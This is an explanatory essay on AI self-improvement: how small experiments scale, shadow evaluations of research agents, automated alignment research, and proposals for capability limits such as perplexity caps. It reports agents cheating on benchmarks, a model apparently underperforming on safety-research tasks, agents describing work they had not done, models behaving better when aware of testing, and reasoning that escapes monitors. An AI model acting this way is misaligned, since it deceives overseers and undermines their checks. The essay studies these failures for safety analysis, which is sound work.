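| Fading gain (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.095) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A loop that tests only the smallest size gives the steady and fading changes the same score and accepts both. It rejects the growing change, which is the best of the three for a large model.

Runs at two sizes would help distinguish steady changes from fading ones. At ten times the smallest size, the losses from the two kinds of change differ by about 0.009. In the speedrun, Prime Intellect accepts an average over eight runs that beats the target by 0.0014, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. A difference of 0.009 should therefore be easy to detect on models of that size. Predicting the gain at a size a million times larger is much harder, because an error of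 0.005 in *b* changes the predicted gain by a factor of two.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some important real changes have behaved like the growing change in the table. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that training efficiency improved 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. They attribute most of the progress to changes that help more as compute increases. The main one was the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Over ten years, the two rates compound to gains of about 58 times and 9,500 times, so a researcher who had measured only small models would have missed more than 99% of the gain at the frontier.

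A smaller example is the arrangement of the two main parts of each transformer layer, which normally run one after the other but can also run side by side. *Simplifying Transformer Models for Faster Training and Better Performance*, which tested simplified layers on models with 100 to 300 million parameters, cites a finding that the side-by-side arrangement improves relative to the usual one as models grow. Autoresearch could easily discard such an idea after a five-minute run and never return to it.

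A self-improving process can achieve far more at full size than it does in small experiments. If its best discoveries are improvements that help more as models get larger, a process confined to small models may plateau only because it has run out of improvements that are detectable at that size.

### Gains that vanish at scale

Small experiments can also make a loop look better than it is. A five-minute limit favours changes that help within five minutes, such as a more aggressive start to training, but these may do nothing for a three-month run. Karpathy writes in the autoresearch README that the loop finds the best model for one computing platform and time budget. His 20 changes passed a test at roughly eight times the size, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than that. Anthropic's agents had already run into this problem in their work on weak supervision.

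Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun would scale or that anyone would use them in real training, which is a reason to treat its results as evidence of how well the agents run experiments. Fable achieved 82% of the progress people had made on one small model, and that figure can't be converted into progress on a large one.

### Abilities the small system lacks

Some questions cannot be studied on a small model at all. *nanochat* trains a model for under $100, and its maker says talking to it is a bit like talking to a kindergartener. The model cannot complete a coding task that takes hours, so experiments on it cannot show which training would make a model better at such tasks. A self-improving system most needs to be good at long coding and research tasks.

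If the agent is too weak, the self-improvement loop may not start. In Rank and colleagues' March results, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking left the base models' average score almost unchanged. A study that used only those two agents would have put the limit on improvement at zero, a few months before better agents closed most of the gap on one base model. The self-rewriting agents had the same problem with gpt-oss-20b, which produced broken code when larger models did not.

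No scaling law for the loss will reliably predict sudden changes in what a model can do, because these can happen while the loss falls smoothly. For example, an agent that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

### Which conclusions about a ceiling survive

Positive results from small experiments hold up best. If an agent post-trains a 4-billion-parameter model nearly as well as the model's developers did, then agents can do that job, and later agents will probably do it at least as well. A small experiment can therefore establish a minimum for what self-improvement can achieve.

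A plateau in a small experiment is weak evidence that no further improvement is possible. It may come from the agent, the time limit, the files the agent could edit, the test, or the size of the model being trained, and most of these are different inside a large company. The evidence is stronger if the plateau stays at the same level when researchers vary these conditions one at a time. Prime Intellect varied the agent by comparing 18 models, and the level of the plateau changed.

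It is also uncertain whether small loops understate or overstate the gains possible at full size. They miss gains that appear only at scale, but they can run thousands of experiments, which nobody can do at full size. A company can get round this limit by testing in stages, and Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to have agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger ones. Suppose the final training run uses a million units of compute. The company could try 700 ideas at 1 unit each, the best 20 at 100 units each and the best 4 at 10,000 units each. That comes to 42,700 units, about 4% of the compute for the final run. But an idea that helps only at scale would fail in the first stage. To catch it, the company would have to start at 10,000 units per idea, and 700 such trials would use seven times as much compute as the final run.

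Companies therefore face the same problem as outsiders. If small experiments predict large ones well, automated research at a company can be fast and cheap, and outsiders can learn a lot about it from small studies. If they predict badly, outsiders learn little from small studies, but the company's automated research also has to wait for expensive large runs, which slows self-improvement. The worrying case is when some kinds of gain carry over to large models and others don't, and only the company has run enough experiments at intermediate sizes to know which.

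Companies could close some of that gap by publishing how many changes pass each stage. Karpathy's figures show what this might look like, with about 20 successes among 700 trials on the small model and an 11% saving on the larger one. A company could report that, for example, 30% of the gains from its small models remained at 100 times the size and 10% at 10,000 times, without describing any of the changes. Evaluators could then adjust small-study results for the usual losses. Publishing these figures would help rivals somewhat, but far less than a list of the changes that worked.

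### When the small study is the recipe

Small studies can also produce methods that work on large models. Keller Jordan and others developed an optimizer called Muon in 2024 while competing to train the same 124-million-parameter model that Prime Intellect's agents later worked on. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. People invented Muon, but an agent in the same contest could in principle find the next such method. The contest's winning code is customarily published.

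Small experiments are more informative when their results hold for large models, but they are also riskier to publish, because the results may give every developer a cheaper way to train those models. Results that don't transfer are harmless to release but reveal little about large models. Researchers don't know which kind they have before they run the larger test. Karpathy and Prime Intellect published their changes, and Prime Intellect also released the agents' notes and the logs of all its runs.

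Withholding the results of ordinary tuning would achieve little. Eighteen models without internet access arrived at much the same ideas, all close to published methods, so a developer could have an agent find them again. The case for caution is stronger when a method is new and its advantage grows with model size. Researchers could check for this growth by testing the change at two or three sizes, which would also improve the study. If the gain increases, they could show the change to a few outside experts before publishing the code.

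The experimental tasks may be more useful than the recipes. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds a large supply of post-training tasks and uses agents' attempts at them to train a model to do post-training. It also lists several systems that raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving the agent better tools for planning, finding data and keeping records. So a benchmark that outsiders built to measure automated AI research can also help developers improve that automation. Researchers could keep some tasks private, which would also preserve them as held-out tests, but it would make the results harder for other groups to check.

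## Shadow evaluations: testing whether a released model can do open-ended AI research

Every research loop described so far had a score to raise, such as training speed or the share of coding tasks solved. Much AI research has no such score. Researchers must decide what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an idea, and they may not know for months whether they chose well. If AI systems can do only the scored part, people will limit how fast the rest can go. In the summer of 2026, a Princeton-led group tested whether a model that anyone could pay to use could do the unscored part.

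### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduce a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They take a good paper that is finished but unpublished, give its central question to an AI agent, and ask the original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so weak work is unlikely to impress them.

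The usual alternative is blind peer review, which a few AI-written papers have passed. But peer review is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

The two test papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The question in one was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The task in the other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as clinical records, has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. In both main runs the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw.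 It had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for chips, web access and five days, and it could send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave no hints about the answers and stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

### Two rejections

| Authors' rating | Personality traits | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
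| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and compiled complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered that part expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Its literature reviews impressed the authors, and its first hypotheses resembled their own early ones.

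It did much worse once those hypotheses ran into trouble. In the personality run it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. In the detector run it tried a few signals from inside the model, mostly on artificially altered data, and concluded from their failure that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

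Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs used less than half of the API credit. The detector run had about $1,770 left, enough for a fresh start.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agent tended to drop its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so its failures seem to come from poor judgement rather than dishonesty.

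### How much to make of them

The experiment had no human control group. A doctoral student with six days and the same budget might well have produced a rejected paper too, since the original authors took months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agent left resources unused and that the reviewers objected to its choices, not to how much it had done. That answers the complaint about time well, but we still don't know how a person would have scored.

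The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, acknowledge in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They recruited some co-authors who disagree with them and published the reviews, along with the logs for one of the two papers. Bias might lead a reviewer to reject a borderline paper, but it is a less likely explanation for rejecting papers that broke the page limit and drew general conclusions from a few failed attempts.

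The harness is harder to rule out. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in Nature, mentions an outside expert who thinks a harness with tighter constraints would have solved some of the problems. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is generally difficult to tell which component of an agent makes it perform better or worse. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model found a real dataset, an improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

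They had also tried to improve the original harness by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs. Fable made broad changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. AIDE² improved a harness with an older Claude model, but it could grade 99 rewrites and keep the best, while Fable had no grades to guide its changes.

### The same model with a score to raise

Opus 4.8 did far better at research when it had a reliable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose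 a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any result. It would then train the open model for about 30 minutes and receive a score.

For each benchmark, the score starts from the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, less than a method that closes 40% on both. If a method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its total score is zero. This makes it hard to get a good score by exploiting a single badly designed benchmark.

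The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a held-out test for each. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, which is still a small increase compared with the jump to a frontier model. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

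Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. With 30 ideas for seven failures, people had about four attempts at each. If all the methods' scores came from the same bell curve, we would expect the best of 150 to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four about 1. So the result doesn't show that a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one.

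An agent with mediocre judgement can succeed by making many attempts if it can use a score to pick the best of 150 ideas. This probably explains most of the difference from the shadow evaluations, where the agent had to decide for itself which of its ideas deserved a second attempt. It also fits Chen, Wen and Kirchner's finding that 30 further runs started from the researchers' ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

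The score still depended on human judgement. Choosing several different benchmarks mattered a great deal, because improvements didn't generalise when the agents optimised for just one. The researchers also had to exclude the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did the same kind of work on an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version's scores on the ten failures close to the released model's. This is a small part of making a model safe, but Anthropic's staff would otherwise have to do it. The result also qualifies the worry that automated research will speed up everything except safety. Safety work can go quickly when it has good benchmarks, but the worry still applies to safety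 work that lacks them.

Companies can also use AI to make a lot of progress while people supply the judgement. METR estimates that Anthropic doubled its pace, presumably in this way. The rejected papers are therefore evidence against AI doing research on its own, but not against it speeding up research that people direct.

### Can models judge research ideas?

If AI systems could judge research as reliably as a benchmark scores a model, open-ended research would become another scored task, and developers could train agents on it. In the shadow evaluations, the agent's own AI reviewer rejected both papers every time. This doesn't show that it can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

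*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time.

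Fable's 60% is weak evidence of any judgement, because we would expect the best of 19 models guessing independently at random to score about 60% on 92 pairs. But two other results suggest that Fable was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

If it got 69% of those right and 60% overall, it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. In these 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, although they, like the human reviewers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so part of the gap comes from a specific bias that developers may be able to correct.

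Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they came out after Fable 5 and were among the strongest models of the time on general agent benchmarks. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank individual models. But if this kind of judgement came automatically with skill at agent tasks, one would expect these two models to show at least some sign of it.

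The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to the pairs on which they were most likely to agree. In the first round, they had 90 minutes for about 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with quick expert opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

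*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas, including automated research, with the papers that research communities went on to write. The AI proposals fell well short, more because they didn't develop similar concrete approaches than because they missed the directions people were pursuing. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI ones furthest behind on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so they probably weren't good ideas that people had overlooked. The shadow evaluations showed the same pattern, with sensible first hypotheses and poor follow-through.

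### A lower bound is not a ceiling

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did under the conditions of the test, which is a lower bound on its ability. A ceiling is a level that the model could not pass under any conditions. If *s* is the score of a model *m* with harness *h* and budget *b*, then

$$s(m,h,b) \;\le\; \max_{h',\,b'} s(m,h',b')$$

The test measures what the model achieves with one harness and budget, which may be less than it could achieve with the best ones. A better setup can narrow that gap, but nobody can try every setup, so a poor score never establishes an upper limit on the model's ability. A high score is a sound lower bound only if it doesn't come from luck, leaked answers or cheating.

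The shadow evaluations set a fairly high lower bound on Opus 4.8's ability, since it can do the engineering for six days of AI research with almost no help. The two rejections reveal very little about the upper limit. They put the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at about 78%, because an agent that wrote acceptable papers that often would still fail twice in a row about once in 20 attempts. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of success, and at that rate both papers would fail about half the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the number of rejections, because they show that both papers failed badly and for similar reasons.

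A model can also score below its ability because it doesn't try. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when coding tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. Its written reasoning mostly contained no obvious decision to hold back. OpenAI had not seen this gap in GPT-5.6 Sol and has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A tester who saw only the 10% result would have underestimated the model by more than a third.

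Most importantly, *m* changes. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the second model that failed at the detector question. The institute stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits.

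Old results often stay in use because nobody updates them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several well-known tests of research agents that were run on models from 2024 and 2025, and reports finding no later results for any of them. One is PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 27% on part of it in early 2025, compared with 41% for people.

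### Has anyone repeated it with a later model?

Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no repeat appears to have come out yet. The closest thing to a repeat is in the natural sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, what follow-up studies they would like to see on their own papers and what conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote 15 such studies, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

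In 114 of them, the paper failed a check for honesty, usually because it described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Opus 4.8 failed this check all 15 times, although Kirgis and colleagues had found its work honest. Their setup included a lead agent told to double-check its assistants, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the papers. The scientists' checklist was also very strict, since a single failed item failed the whole study. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 items would pass them all only about 13% of the time.

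GPT-6 Astra was honest in 11 of 15 studies and GPT-5.6 Sol in six, which suggests quick improvement. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead needs an independent check. An agent that failed all 15 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 18%. This limit is much tighter than the one from the shadow evaluations, but it applies only to these tasks, these harnesses and a demanding standard.

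The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it judged its own work unfinished. The agents still took only about 14 hours per study on average. Stopping early with inadequate work seems to be a common weakness in current agents, and developers have good reason to train it away.

### What a developer can learn about an unreleased model

A developer with a stronger model in-house can usually treat a released model's results as a minimum for the stronger one. This assumption is fairly safe for engineering but less so for judgement, where newer models have sometimes scored lower.

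The failures are most useful as a list of things for the developer to check in the new model, such as whether it starts again after repeated rejections or tests an idea properly before dropping it. It would be unwise to count on any of these weaknesses as a safeguard, since at least one changed form with a different model and harness. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its money too soon.

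The developer can also run shadow evaluations itself, and is better placed to do so than outsiders because it has a steady supply of finished but unpublished research by its own staff. Outsiders have to find new papers each time. The personality paper, for example, has since been published, so a new model could look it up. A company would need about 32 questions per model to have an 80% chance of telling a model that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. At $3,000 a question, that is $96,000 of API credit per model, plus chips and several days of work for each reviewer. The reviewers' time would probably cost the most, but the expense is small compared with the value of knowing whether a model can do research without people.

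Outsiders, by contrast, can test only the models they can access. When Kirgis and colleagues published in August, Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for two months and was already training its successors. The team couldn't evaluate Fable 5 because of the restriction on AI development work. That restriction was meant to limit how much the model speeds up AI research, but it also kept outsiders from measuring that effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes other evaluators whose science questions went to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a test, with the switch recorded only in a separate log.

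Outsiders now have a better model to test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level by comparison with a capable research engineer, so a model could reach it and still fail a shadow evaluation, much as Opus 4.8 combined good engineering with poor judgement. If the original authors regularly accepted a model's papers, that model would be much closer to the Critical level, and its developer should want to know this before letting it run more of the company's own research.

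## Proposals to agree on a capability limit

If a company found that its new model could do research without people, it could hold the model back, but its rivals would carry on. The thresholds in company safety policies have the same weakness, because each binds only the company that wrote it. Three proposals, from March 2024, June 2026 and November 2026, call for a limit that would apply to everyone.

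### Human approval: the Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as copying. They wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

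This line limits training and internal use much more than release. A company could sell a very strong model without crossing it, provided people had approved every improvement. It is less clear what counts as approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself for 80 rounds without anyone having to approve each change. On a strict reading it crossed the line, but its makers could say they approved the whole run when they started it.

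In some loops, a person could feasibly approve each change. Karpathy's agent kept only 20 changes from two days of experiments, so reviewing them for ten minutes each would take little more than three hours. Understanding the changes is harder. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its even more capable successor is safe. A company could then get approval for every change without people controlling anything.

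### An option to pause

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause frontier AI development, with a way for developers to verify each other's compliance. Anthropic offered to slow down only if its rivals did too. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches recalls calling this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would never slow down.

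Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the idea more specific on 30 November. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

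The waiting period limits internal use, which the restriction on Fable 5 did not restrict. Suppose a company trains a new best model every 60 days and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, so the company would produce about 19% fewer models a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 150 days, and the company would produce 60% fewer. The real effect would be smaller because the company would continue its research with older models during the wait.

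A wait does not reduce the gain from each round, so a process with a feedback ratio above 1 would still accelerate. But a fixed wait has more effect as research gets faster. Even if AI could design and train its successor in an hour, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year. The delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor example similarly slowed the chain reaction.

Verification is the weak point. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the postponed training run or will see when it starts. The company also decides for itself which work is exempt from the 14-day wait. There is some indirect evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

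Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a better check. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. They could see training schedules and records of what each model is working on. This would also reduce the public's dependence on METR, although the evaluators would still be there at Anthropic's invitation unless a law required them.

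### A limit relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. It sets out two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the safeguards should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

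This proposal mainly limits development, whether or not the company releases the result. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) objects that they gave no number, deadline or arbiter and no role for government. It adds that in May 2023 the two had already suggested an annual cap on the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy, so the new version is in some ways vaguer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

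Agreeing on the safeguards may be as hard as agreeing on the limit. In October, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group's spreadsheet ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure the AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied because people imagined different outcomes. Someone who expects AI to become a better hacker will want stronger cybersecurity, but that would help little if the AI came to understand the world in ways people could not follow.

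### Perplexity

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it has not trained on, one token at a time, and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

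If the model gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that alternates between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the formula averages logarithms, which means confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. A perfect predictor would score 1. Companies use scaling laws to forecast the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity and is about 2.08 for a perplexity of 8.

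*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexities of the company's models on its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, the models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the range he describes is close to 2, where a model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

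Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. There may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The company's November internal model scored 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter the window around February 2027 and leave it by about the end of March, whereas at the old rate it would take almost a year and a half to enter it.

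The curve is not a direct measure of self-improvement. Pachocki attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

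Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because they may divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 400-byte passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8, the second has 1.0. Dividing the total log-perplexity by the number of bytes solves this, and both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting scores this way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, but the comparison was fair only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI had let it use the test data. A standard would need test data that every developer could be scored on and none could train on, so an independent body would probably have to hold the data.

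Pachocki also admits that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so the score can't reach zero. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.50, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same move removes 55%. The people who set a limit would not know which of these improvements they were allowing.

Perplexity also doesn't provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman want. Even small language models predict the next token better than people do, so human performance can't serve as the baseline for a limit on AI.

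### Anthropic's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The numbers below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Losses are comparable only within one company, because each company uses its own test data.

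| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

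Anthropic's strongest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A limit that applied only to released models would therefore already lag well behind what the company uses for its own research.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. This later stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well, and it took OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 points while their loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's August model also had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower capability score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had found a much closer link in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*,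 which reported that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks. But they compared pretrained models, before companies relied so heavily on reinforcement learning.

He also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use test data in a different format from the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Hiding a high capability score is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Distorting the loss would make it less useful for research, but the company could keep an accurate version for itself.

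The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

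OpenAI still has a good reason to worry about pretraining, because models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve along with them. These monitors probably will improve, but monitoring gets safer only if they improve at least as fast as the models they monitor.

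### Could perplexity limit a self-improving system?

As Pachocki points out, perplexity measures the model regardless of how much of the work AI did, so developers don't have to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. They can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones and stop before they exceed the limit. Tests of a finished model's abilities come later, when staff may already be using it.

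Many of the self-improving systems that outsiders have studied would never have triggered a limit on loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both improved without changing a model's weights, so the model's loss stayed the same. An automated researcher can work on both pretraining and the harness, but a limit on loss covers only the gains from pretraining.

A research loop might also be very good at finding ways around the limit. If a company asked for the most capable system with a loss above 0.70, the loop would try reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning, and keep whatever made the system more capable. It could do this without breaking any rule or intending to cheat.

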